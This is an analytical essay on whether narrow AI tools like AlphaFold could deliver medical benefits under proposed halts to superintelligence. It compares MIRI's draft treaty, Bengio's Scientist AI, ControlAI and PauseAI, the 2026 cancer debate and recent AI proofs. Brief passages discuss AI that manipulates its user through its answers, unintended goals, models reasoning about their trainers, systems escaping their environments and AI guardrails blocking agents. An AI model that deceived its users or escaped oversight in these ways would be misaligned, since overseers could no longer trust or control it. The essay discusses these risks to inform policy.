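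AlphaFold 2 would narrowly avoid supervision, since its final training run took a little under 10<sup>22</sup> operations, at a rate of at most about 10<sup>16</sup> per second. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside the monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can do 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so a university could retrain AlphaFold 2 on unmonitored chips.

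However, DeepMind might not have been able to develop AlphaFold 2 there. The draft counts large searches over design choices as training if they adjust a network's parameters. If inspectors counted AlphaFold 2's two training runs and the many trial versions that presumably came before them, the total would probably exceed 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Bigger biological models would easily exceed it. One Chinese protein model used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than half the maximum.

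Scher and colleagues handle such cases with exemptions. The technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe, and exempt developers could go above 10<sup>24</sup> operations under supervision. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that MIRI published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required two thirds of a fifteen-member council to approve exemptions. It normally let developers below the ceiling go ahead if they heard nothing for thirty days. Under the November text they would have to wait for both inspectors to sign, so a quarrel between the two governments unrelated to AI could stall a medical project.

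The rules on training and research name fields of work and do not mention AlphaFold. The research ban may matter more for AlphaFold's successors than the ceiling. A fixed ceiling would, like Aguirre's caps, allow more capable models as training became more efficient, and Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises about threefold a year. Aguirre would lower the caps to compensate, and MIRI would use the research ban to stop the efficiency gains.

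In the website's version of *Article VIII*, which deals with research, the ban covered improvements to any method that developers use for the most advanced models, including network designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, with no exemption for science. AlphaFold 2 was a new design that drew on techniques from language models, so officials could have restricted work of that kind. In August 2025, Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* still described the plan simply as a ban on AI research, with small experiments and the running of existing models allowed. The November text instead permits and encourages narrow AI research on applications such as drug discovery and materials science, provided that the work doesn't advance general abilities.

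That proviso is hard to apply. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of a 2017 paper on machine translation, a fairly narrow application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Under their agreement, an official would have had to guess from translation results that the design would transform general AI. New ideas in protein networks could also turn out to be useful for chatbots, and no one could rule that out in advance.

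Checking what researchers do is harder still, and Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. A researcher might leave an AI company for a new start-up and say that the treaty allows what it builds, and inspectors would have to verify the claim. They could interview people and place auditors inside organisations that used to do advanced AI research. If Google DeepMind started work on a successor to AlphaFold, auditors would very likely be on site.

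People could keep running existing models, including AlphaFold. Developers could also adapt existing general models to medicine, using up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. However, Scher and colleagues say that if an AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so an agreement signed today would probably need such controls. These controls would hardly affect AlphaFold, but they would restrict the general assistants that Aguirre and Tegmark also count as tools.

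MIRI does not offer narrow tools as the reason for governments to sign. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a question-and-answer page on the book's website, doesn't mention AlphaFold or narrow AI. MIRI's answer there is that leaders who understood the danger would sign because they wanted to live, and it suggests that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. Most people now alive would die in that time, so for them the wait is worthwhile only if disaster is otherwise very likely, as MIRI believes, or if tools could prevent most of those deaths.

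### General knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They think the main danger is agency, the capacity to plan and act in pursuit of goals. They would therefore build a "Scientist AI" that learns about the whole world but only explains it and answers questions.

A Scientist AI would combine a world model, which comes up with theories that might explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well, but only one implies that the drug damages the liver. A chatbot might pick the more familiar theory and sound sure of it, whereas a Scientist AI should report a substantial chance of damage.

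Developers train chatbots to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio and colleagues think both kinds of training can produce goals that nobody intended. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it observes. If its data included an article praising a drug, it would have to explain why somebody wrote the article, and one possible explanation is that the drug works.

AlphaFold is a small working example of part of this approach. It learned to match measurements, it attaches a confidence score to its predictions, and it gets no reward when a biologist believes them. But it explains only one kind of data, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work for all kinds at once.

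Bengio's team has in mind jobs that a narrow system could not do. One is to help scientists form and test theories in any field. Another is to act as a guardrail for AI agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocking it if the chance is too high. The guardrail would have to understand actions as different as sending an email, ordering chemicals and changing a program. A collection of narrow systems like AlphaFold could help only with the actions that one of them happened to cover.

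The design partly answers Yudkowsky's 2012 objection to Karnofsky, that an adviser might learn to choose whatever explanation has the best effect on its user. Nobody would score a Scientist AI on the effects of its answers. It is much less clear that a Scientist AI would remain a tool once other people had it. Soares told Rutt that an AI agent is roughly an AI non-agent "plus three lines of code", which give it a goal and keep prompting it to take the next step. Anyone with a system that can predict the results of actions could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make them rich. Gwern's argument that agents beat tools in the market suggests that somebody would use it this way.

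AlphaFold doesn't have this weakness, because no sequence of questions about protein shapes can produce a plan. MIRI would have a more fundamental objection to the Scientist AI: if goals can emerge in an AI trained only on medical facts, they can presumably emerge in one trained on everything, whatever its designers intended. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, and its experiments could settle part of the disagreement.

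### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign a short statement, and more than 100 had signed by December 2025. The statement contrasts "specialised AIs", such as those that advance science and medicine, with superintelligent systems that would threaten national and global security. Its signatories call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. AlphaFold fits the description of a specialised AI, though the statement doesn't name it.

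Most of the AI that people use, such as chatbots, is neither specialised nor superintelligent. Even the word "specialised" is ambiguous, because a company can train a general model a little further on law or medicine and advertise it as specialised. Soares recalled that many start-ups did this in the early days of chatbots, and that GPT-4 then beat their products at their own specialities. Unlike AlphaFold, these products were built on general models.

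ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024, is meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would ban systems that can escape from their environments and AI that improves other AI. They would also require models to be bounded and predictable, and license any above a certain size. These rules would apply to narrow systems too, so a program that did nothing except invent better training methods for AI would be banned.

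PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, wants governments to pause the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that the systems are safe. It cites image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example of AI the pause would not affect. Because the pause would cover only general systems, AlphaFold would be exempt however powerful it was.

### Three systems under each test

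Three examples make the differences easier to see. The first is AlphaFold 2. The second is a medical model like the one in MIRI's note, which reasons about medicine after training on filtered facts. The third is a general model in the spirit of the Scientist AI, which answers questions on any subject but never acts. Suppose that training took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the medical model and 10<sup>26</sup> for the general one. The groups haven't ruled on these cases, so the answers below are inferences from their tests.

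| Test | AlphaFold 2 | Medicine-only model | General model that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: little computation, or an exemption | Allowed | Banned unless exempt as medical technology | Banned |
| Bengio's team: no agency | Allowed | Allowed if it only answers questions | Allowed |
| ControlAI's statement: specialised, not superintelligent | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path*: no forbidden abilities, and a licence if large | Allowed | Probably needs a licence | Banned if it can improve AI; otherwise needs a licence |
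| PauseAI: narrow, or no more powerful than GPT-4 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Paused |

Bengio's team proposed a way to build AI rather than a law, so its row shows only which kind of system the team would consider safe. Aguirre's test counts strong properties. It would put the medical model in the same low tier as AlphaFold and the general model at least one tier higher.

AlphaFold passes every test, so its success is no reason to prefer one over another. The medical model, however, shows a tension between MIRI's draft agreement and its note. Under the agreement, the director-general could approve the model as medical technology, and it could then exceed the ceiling under supervision. According to the note, most ways of running such a project would kill everyone if it succeeded in producing a powerful enough AI. The technical body could pause training if it saw worrying behaviour, but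 a pause is much weaker than ending the project at the first sign of it. If MIRI believes its note, the exemption for medical technology should be limited to systems like AlphaFold, whose task has an end.

The disagreement over the general model is about where the danger comes from. Bengio's team thinks developers can leave agency out and keep the knowledge, while MIRI thinks that enough intelligence brings goals with it. Researchers could begin to investigate this cheaply by training a series of models of increasing size on filtered medical facts and checking what each had inferred about computers and people. Under the computation limits in MIRI's draft, they could do this without permission up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about the scale of AlphaFold 2. If the larger models began to reason about the people training them, even narrow medical AI would look much less safe than AlphaFold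 makes it seem. Finding no such reasoning would be less informative, because the models that might cure diseases would probably be much larger.

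## AlphaFold's record in medicine and the 2026 argument about curing cancer

Leaders of AI companies often promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, which makes any halt look like a decision to let patients die. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggested in 2024 that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, replied on 16 March 2026 in the essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. Until then campaigners had mostly argued that AI tools could do a great deal for medicine. Javorsky added that superintelligence would do much less than its builders promise, because cancer research isn't held back by a shortage of intelligence.

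### One problem with the right data

Javorsky attributes AlphaFold's success to taking on "one well-defined challenge". She groups it with the specialised systems that companies and universities already use to design drugs and predict which ones will be toxic. In her account, AI does best where the rules are complete, as in chess, or where good data are plentiful. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, and doctors may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, whereas the result of a chess game is known immediately.

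In a 30 April interview with Tristan Harris for Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky said that people think of AlphaFold as an AI breakthrough, but "it is a data story" just as much. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, but cancer researchers have no such archive. According to Javorsky, the United States doesn't even have a shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that hospitals already produce.

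A cancer archive would be harder to build than the Protein Data Bank was. A protein's sequence and main shape stay the same from year to year, but a tumour keeps changing and its cells carry different mutations. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that a biopsy captures only a few of those cells at one moment, and that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells evolve. An archive that could train an AlphaFold for cancer would need years of records on many patients, including their treatments and outcomes.

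Money is probably not the main difficulty in collecting cancer data. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of working out a single protein structure at around $100,000 or more. At that price, the roughly 130,000 different structures that laboratories have deposited cost at least $13 billion, which is less than two years of the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion annual budget. A government could afford to spend as much on cancer data, but it would still have to wait years for the disease to develop. Javorsky's model for collecting the data is the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about twenty years and measured thousands of things in their bodies.

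Some of the obstacles Javorsky describes have little to do with science. She points out that patients still can't get halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with the help of AI and validated in 2020. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, and a drug that few people take won't repay the cost of its trials. Trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease are also slow, because researchers usually have to follow patients for five or six years. They could learn much sooner whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked, because people who catch the disease show symptoms within seven to ten days.

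Her general evidence that intelligence isn't the bottleneck is weaker than these examples. She argues that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and by some estimates every 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals hardly changed. The Center for Humane Technology corrected two of her claims in the interview. The 73-day figure comes from a 2011 paper that gives no method for it, and doctors can cure some complex chronic diseases, including hepatitis C and some types of leukaemia, though she said nobody had cured one. The American death rate from cancer has in fact fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke. Even if all her figures were right, they would also fit a shortage of intelligence, because nobody can read all the papers and there may be too few minds able to make sense of them.

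Javorsky also argues that no computer could simulate a human body, because a planet covered in AI chips would need about as long as the universe has existed to simulate one person for a week. AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt that this limit matters. Simulating how a protein folds was also far too slow, and DeepMind got around the problem by training AlphaFold on examples. A cancer model could perhaps do the same if it had the examples, so her argument about data is the one that matters.

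Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed with most of the essay but wrote in *F Cancer* that Javorsky underrates how much depends on finding the right algorithm. AlphaFold's history supports him. Every team at the 2020 CASP contest could train on the same public archive, yet DeepMind's error was about a third of its nearest rival's. The data were necessary, but by then the other teams lacked a good enough method. Nobody knows whether a better method could extract a similar discovery from existing cancer data.

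AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, on the essay's website, sets out Javorsky's plan. The first part lists developers of AI tools that deserve money and attention. The second covers general cancer care, and much of it needs no AI, such as reducing smoking and giving more people access to screening. The third lists ten obstacles to remove. For example, it calls for researchers to measure what a healthy body looks like and to publish failed experiments as well as successful ones, and for governments to make curing a disease more profitable than treating it for life.

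She gives most weight to finding early signs that a treatment is working. If a blood test could show within months what now takes years to see, trials could be much shorter and drugs for early disease would be worth developing. But confirming that the test is reliable would itself take years, because researchers would have to follow patients through at least one full course of the disease.

Javorsky's promise therefore has conditions. AI tools can do a great deal for cancer patients if governments also collect the data and reform how they fund and test drugs, but a halt to superintelligence wouldn't bring about those changes by itself. She contrasts the cancer institute's budget with the $540 billion that she says private investors were expected to spend in 2026 on the race to superintelligence. That money wouldn't necessarily go to cancer research if governments stopped the race. Investors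 avoid new antibiotics because they lose money on them, and a halt wouldn't change that.

### What biologists have done with AlphaFold

Millions of people have used AlphaFold's database. Google DeepMind (2025) counted more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that use parts of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The second number is larger because it includes papers connected to AlphaFold only through other papers they cite. Neither number shows what biologists would have done without AlphaFold. Several groups of researchers tried to find out in 2025 and 2026.

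Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used data on 5 million papers, patents and protein structures to study how scientists' work changed after they started building on AlphaFold 2. They compared these scientists with a matched group of structural biologists whose careers had looked similar beforehand, and with scientists who built on other leading advances in the field. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the matched structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers.

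The results for medicine were mixed. Researchers who used AlphaFold were 9.3% more likely to publish work related to disease. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as ordinary papers in the field to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who used it saw no increase in such citations. They may have used AlphaFold on projects that doctors would have cited anyway. Patents were between 22.6% and 34.2% more likely to cite AlphaFold-based work, but the other leading advances did about as well. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, written by the team behind the study, calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for the study.

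Even careful matching can't rule out that better scientists took up AlphaFold first. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to use it successfully. Such scientists tend to have bigger laboratories and better ideas, and two researchers with similar records in 2020 may have had different plans for 2022. Some of the 45% to 49% is therefore probably due to the scientists rather than to AlphaFold.

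Hill and Stein, two economists, avoided much of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. When DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021, biologists learned a great deal about proteins without an experimental structure, but little about those that already had one. If AlphaFold mattered, research on the first group should have grown faster afterwards. Hill and Stein followed about 570,000 of the better-studied proteins, only 8% of which already had an experimental structure. Basic research on the proteins without one rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Papers about them were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to something else.

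They also found that laboratories kept solving structures at almost the same rate as before. This can be consistent with a 45% rise among AlphaFold's users. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If the teams behind them produced 45% more than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7% higher, and year-to-year variation could easily hide a rise that small. Many biologists used the predictions to speed up their experiments. A crystallographer can use a predicted shape as a first draft when interpreting X-ray measurements. Previously, that draft had to come from the solved structure of a related protein.

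It is disputed whether AlphaFold led biologists to study unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it predicts poorly, before and after the release. Where the predictions were confident throughout, laboratories deposited 41% more structures, and 64% more follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

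Sun and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They classified 245,396 deposited structures by whether anyone had worked on a similar protein before. The share of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above its earlier trend. They also found more attention to previously neglected human genes.

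The results overlap more than their summaries suggest, since a share can stop falling while the number of new proteins stays flat. But they do disagree, because Mohnen and Gans report fewer structures from unfamiliar protein families, and Sun's team found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins AlphaFold predicts well. Mohnen and Gans seem more reliable on laboratory work because they compare proteins within the same years, whereas Sun's team assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued through a period that included a pandemic. Hill and Stein agree with Sun's team that AlphaFold broadened later research that uses the structures.

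The dispute matters for tool AI because future models will be trained on the results of today's experiments. According to Mohnen and Gans, laboratories are depositing more structures of proteins in alternative shapes and of proteins attached to other molecules. Drug designers need both, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single shape for a protein and leaves out the molecules attached to it. A successor trained on the larger archive should be better at such cases, but may be no better at proteins unlike any that laboratories have solved.

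### From a protein's shape to a drug

Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on early drug research, using a public database of published tests of whether candidate molecules stick to a protein. In the three years after the release, researchers did not test more molecules against the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so some increase may be hidden. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists need to do more basic research on these proteins before anyone can use them as drug targets.

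A scientist writing in Cancer Research UK's *Has AI solved drug discovery?* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 2's public models have doubled the number of druggable proteins available to researchers, meaning proteins with a place where a drug could plausibly attach. But a drug company also needs a reason to think that a drug attached there would help a patient, and AlphaFold doesn't show whether a protein matters in any disease. Biologists learn that one protein at a time, whereas information about where drugs might attach arrived for hundreds of thousands of proteins in a single month.

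Some of the most sought-after drug targets remain out of reach. Researchers have tried for decades to find a drug against c-Myc, a protein that drives many cancers, and AlphaFold 3's public server can't predict its structure, according to Cancer Research UK. Much of c-Myc has no fixed shape until it binds to a partner, so there is little structure to predict. Accuracy is a problem even for proteins with a stable shape. A chemist choosing between two versions of a molecule may need to know the binding pocket more precisely than a biologist who only wants to know the protein's overall shape. *AlphaFold in drug discovery* (Henderson, 2026) concludes that whether a prediction is good enough for a chemist's decision depends heavily on the target and the question.

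Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as discovered by AI had yet reached the market. This doesn't show that AlphaFold has failed medicine. DeepMind released the first predictions in July 2021, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, so a project that began with an AlphaFold structure would normally still be in progress. But campaigners who cite AlphaFold as proof that tools can cure diseases are still relying on a forecast of what it will do.

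The clearest test will come from Isomorphic Labs, a drug company founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Google DeepMind calls it one of the most exciting examples of AlphaFold's impact. First trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, and it takes years more to learn whether a cancer drug helps people live longer. If Isomorphic designs a molecule that fits its target perfectly, but the tumour can grow without that protein, the drug will fail even though AlphaFold worked correctly. Such failures are normal. Javorsky says that over 90% of the treatments that work in mice do not work in people, and a better-fitting molecule doesn't address the main reasons.

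Isomorphic is also an awkward example for Javorsky. Her roadmap lists it among the "true builders", in contrast to the big technology companies, but Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. The tool campaigners cite most often and the company most likely to turn it into medicines both come from a corporation that is racing to build general AI. A ban that exempted these tools would not stop Alphabet from making them, though it might give the company less reason to fund them.

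### Whether superintelligence would meet the same obstacles

If a tool as accurate as AlphaFold has changed medicine this little in five years, it is poor evidence for campaigners' claim that tools can deliver most of what patients want. Campaigners can answer, as Javorsky does, that missing data and slow trials are the cause and would hold up a superintelligence too. That answer supports their claim that patients would lose little from a halt, but weakens their claim about what tools can deliver. The loss is the difference between what superintelligence would have cured and what tools will cure, and it can be small simply because neither would cure much for a long time.

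Javorsky's roadmap is meant to remove the obstacles to curing cancer. If it succeeds, a more capable AI could use a complete archive of cancer data and trials that finish in months, and intelligence might well become the bottleneck. Her argument that superintelligence would add little therefore weakens as her roadmap fixes the health system.

How much general agents could do in the meantime depends on the obstacle. They would still have to wait for results from patients. If a cancer drug takes ten years to develop and following patients takes six of them, doing everything else instantly would save four years. Many ways of generating data also require physical work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotechnology company that works on ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory biology, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals. A superintelligence might design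 better robots, but somebody would still have to build them and install them in laboratories.

Agents could do more about the failure rate. Suppose a hundred cancer drugs enter human trials and ten work. Nobody can shorten the six years, and Javorsky rightly says that the number of patients available for trials is limited. But if something better at biology chose the hundred drugs and fifty worked, patients would get five times as many treatments from the same trials. This is the most plausible route by which superintelligence could bring large medical benefits quickly, and AlphaFold contributes little to it, because the hard part is knowing which proteins matter. Whether it would work depends on how much we can learn about that from existing data, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find out what the data don't show.

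Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at the magazine The Argument, has a related doubt. She expects AI to transform a great deal, but thinks language models do well at tasks where somebody can verify the answer, and that curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody can. Her colleague Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, is more hopeful, and points out that AI leaders mean different things by "curing cancer". When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says that AlphaFold will one day cure cancer, he means that tools will speed up the search for drugs. Amodei means that AI will improve itself until it can solve everything. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer.

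A prohibition on superintelligence would leave Hassabis's promise intact but prevent Amodei's. ChatGPT helped the dog's owner find the people, machines and techniques to make a vaccine, though it did not design the vaccine itself. AlphaFold cannot give that kind of help, so only campaigners who would allow general assistants, and not just narrow systems, can claim this benefit. Demsas also notes that the five-year survival rate for breast cancer is nearly 100% when doctors find it before it spreads, and about a third once it has spread to distant organs. For that disease, a narrow tool that reads scans could save many people without curing anybody's advanced cancer.

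### Pierson's choice

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, accepts that AlphaFold "has not yet yielded revolutions in drug development" and still wants AI to slow down. She made the argument in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026.

Pierson carries a genetic mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers. One in four carriers develop breast cancer by 40. She wrote the essay at 35, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries. Amodei was once her mentor, and if he is right about superhuman AI, she is among the people with the most to gain. But she doubts the cure is near, because cancer data come from experiments and trials that can't run at the speed of computers. She adds that scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have.

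Her case for delay rests instead on the effects more powerful AI will have on everything else, which she says institutions aren't ready for. If a cure for cancer were the only result of building it, she writes, she would cheer for its arrival. In a passage quoted by Transformer, she says, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", even if it means losing her fertility, so that people can approach the change more carefully. This is a sounder argument for slowing down than the one from AlphaFold, since it doesn't require tools to be enough. If the dangers are as serious as she thinks, it would hold even if AlphaFold never led to a drug.

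Some arithmetic supports her. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so twenty more years of it would kill about 200 million, or roughly 2.4% of the people now alive. Even if superintelligence would cure every cancer on the day it arrived and tools would cure none, a twenty-year wait would save more lives than it lost, provided it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. People who put the danger well above that should be willing to wait for a cancer cure. The case for hurrying has to rest on other diseases too, and above all on ageing, which contributes to most deaths.

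Pierson accepts a risk to herself in return for a benefit to everyone, but that choice is harder to make for other people, and a halt would impose it on patients with advanced cancer who would not choose it. Javorsky makes the opposite complaint, that the companies tell patients to wait for a future cure while people die of problems medicine could fix today. Neither Pierson nor Javorsky has asked patients which wait they would prefer.

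Pierson also describes a case in which caution about a general model directly hindered medical research. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it at first blocked answers to most basic biology questions, fearing that people might use the model to develop bioweapons. The company called the measure temporary, but it made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down. A narrow tool that predicts protein structures needs far fewer such restrictions. But Pierson's own students benefit most from general models. They now describe an analysis of medical data in plain English and leave the AI to write the code, and one of them had just made a medical discovery with its help. Pierson wants scientists to make fuller use of chatbots as well as AlphaFold.

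### A tool against a workforce

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to advance faster, has made the sharpest prediction that AlphaFold will matter little. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, he argues that billions of people alive today would benefit from faster medical and economic progress, and that AI's effects over billions of years are too hard to predict to outweigh this benefit. He would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for a reduction of one point.

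When a commenter called titotal asked how fast AI should go, another commenter, Guy Raveh, replied that the world need not choose one speed for everything. It seemed to him that most of AI's scientific advances so far had come from biological systems like AlphaFold, while language models had created most of the problems, so developers could speed up the first and slow down the second. This is a version of the separation claim in which tools are accelerated as well as spared. Raveh's premise was already becoming outdated in April, when Harris interviewed Javorsky and pointed out that AI had begun to solve problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved in decades. The premise holds up better in biology, where AlphaFold was still the best-known success.

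Barnett answered on 21 March that this was not his view. He expects AlphaFold to have a much smaller effect on health and wellbeing than general-purpose agents that can replace human workers across many jobs. He argues that medical progress depends on the industries that make and deliver treatments as well as on research. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. For the same reason, he predicts that better medical AI alone won't cure cancer or reverse ageing.

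Barnett's argument is surprisingly close to Javorsky's. Both think that applying intelligence to medicine isn't enough, and that the obstacles lie outside the science itself. But Javorsky wants governments to reform institutions and pay for data, with narrow tools to help, while Barnett wants millions of artificial workers to build whatever is missing. The obstacles she describes don't count against his proposal, because they are part of his reason for making it. A campaigner who cites AlphaFold against Barnett is comparing a good tool with an additional workforce.

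The evidence so far supports half of Barnett's argument. Hill and Stein found a clear rise in basic research but none in early drug testing, as one would expect if AlphaFold had sped up only one narrow part of a long process. The claim that general agents would speed up the rest is a forecast, and trials take as long for agents as for people. Barnett's workforce could shorten trials only by building better tests of whether treatments work, and developing those tests would also require patients.

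He also argues that what makes people fear general agents would make them good at speeding up progress, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful. Fable 5 is an example, because the questions that Anthropic blocked were ones that cancer researchers needed to ask. But this trade-off doesn't mean that every gain in safety brings an equal loss in usefulness. An assistant that proposes an experiment and waits for a scientist to approve it is a little slower than an agent that goes ahead, but an afternoon of checking hardly matters in a six-year trial. Requiring human approval slows progress most where the work is fast, as in software. Much of medicine is slow, so it may be one of the fields where keeping human control slows progress least.

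Little of the remaining work on hepatitis C may be scientific. According to figures that Demsas collected, the drugs cure 95% of the patients who take them, but about two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. A successor to AlphaFold or a superintelligent chemist would not help those people, because effective drugs already exist. Barnett's agents might find these patients, fill in the forms and keep track of the pills, but nurses could also do this if someone paid them.

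## 2026: scientific results from general agents and from narrow models

Medical treatments have to be tested in patients whether they come from tools or agents, so it could take decades to see how much more agents can do in medicine. Mathematicians can check an answer in days, and in 2026 general-purpose AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. None of the year's best-known proofs came from a narrow model like AlphaFold, so they are the best evidence so far against the coverage claim, the idea that such tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. But in the same year, a narrow model from Google DeepMind forecast hurricane paths better than the US government's forecasters did.

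### Three proofs

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, this was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Ten more results followed in August, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and more than 370 followed on 6 October.

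One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about problems that computers can solve only approximately. One such problem, Max Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Finding the best division of a large network takes far too long, but a standard method always gets at least about 88% as many links as the best one. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving the hardest problems of this type exactly.

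Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards such a proof for as long as he had known her, found this one nearly unreadable without AI help. To find out what one component of the argument guaranteed, she asked Astra, OpenAI's own model, which put the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She called the construction at the centre of the proof "some alien craziness". Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, had accepted the proof, but Aaronson wrote that apparently no human yet understood it, or almost any of the other results.

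People probably did little to steer this proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of the October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI published one such prompt after an earlier proof of a fifty-year-old conjecture. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof of Unique Games.

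Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked differently with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. It had been open for more than 150 years. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked in a simplified setting, then found the right place in number theory to try them. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The two had worked together for months, though the statement's timeline covers only the six weeks from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise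 of the person guiding the AI.

Google DeepMind's result of 2 December fell somewhere between the two. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for each odd prime, a certain part of this group has an average size of exactly 2 across one large family of fields. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971, but proved no other case for the next 55 years. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that for the prime 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. The best bound, from 2000, exceeded the expected total by a factor that grows like the fourth root of the size of the fields, or about a thousand for fields of size up to a trillion.

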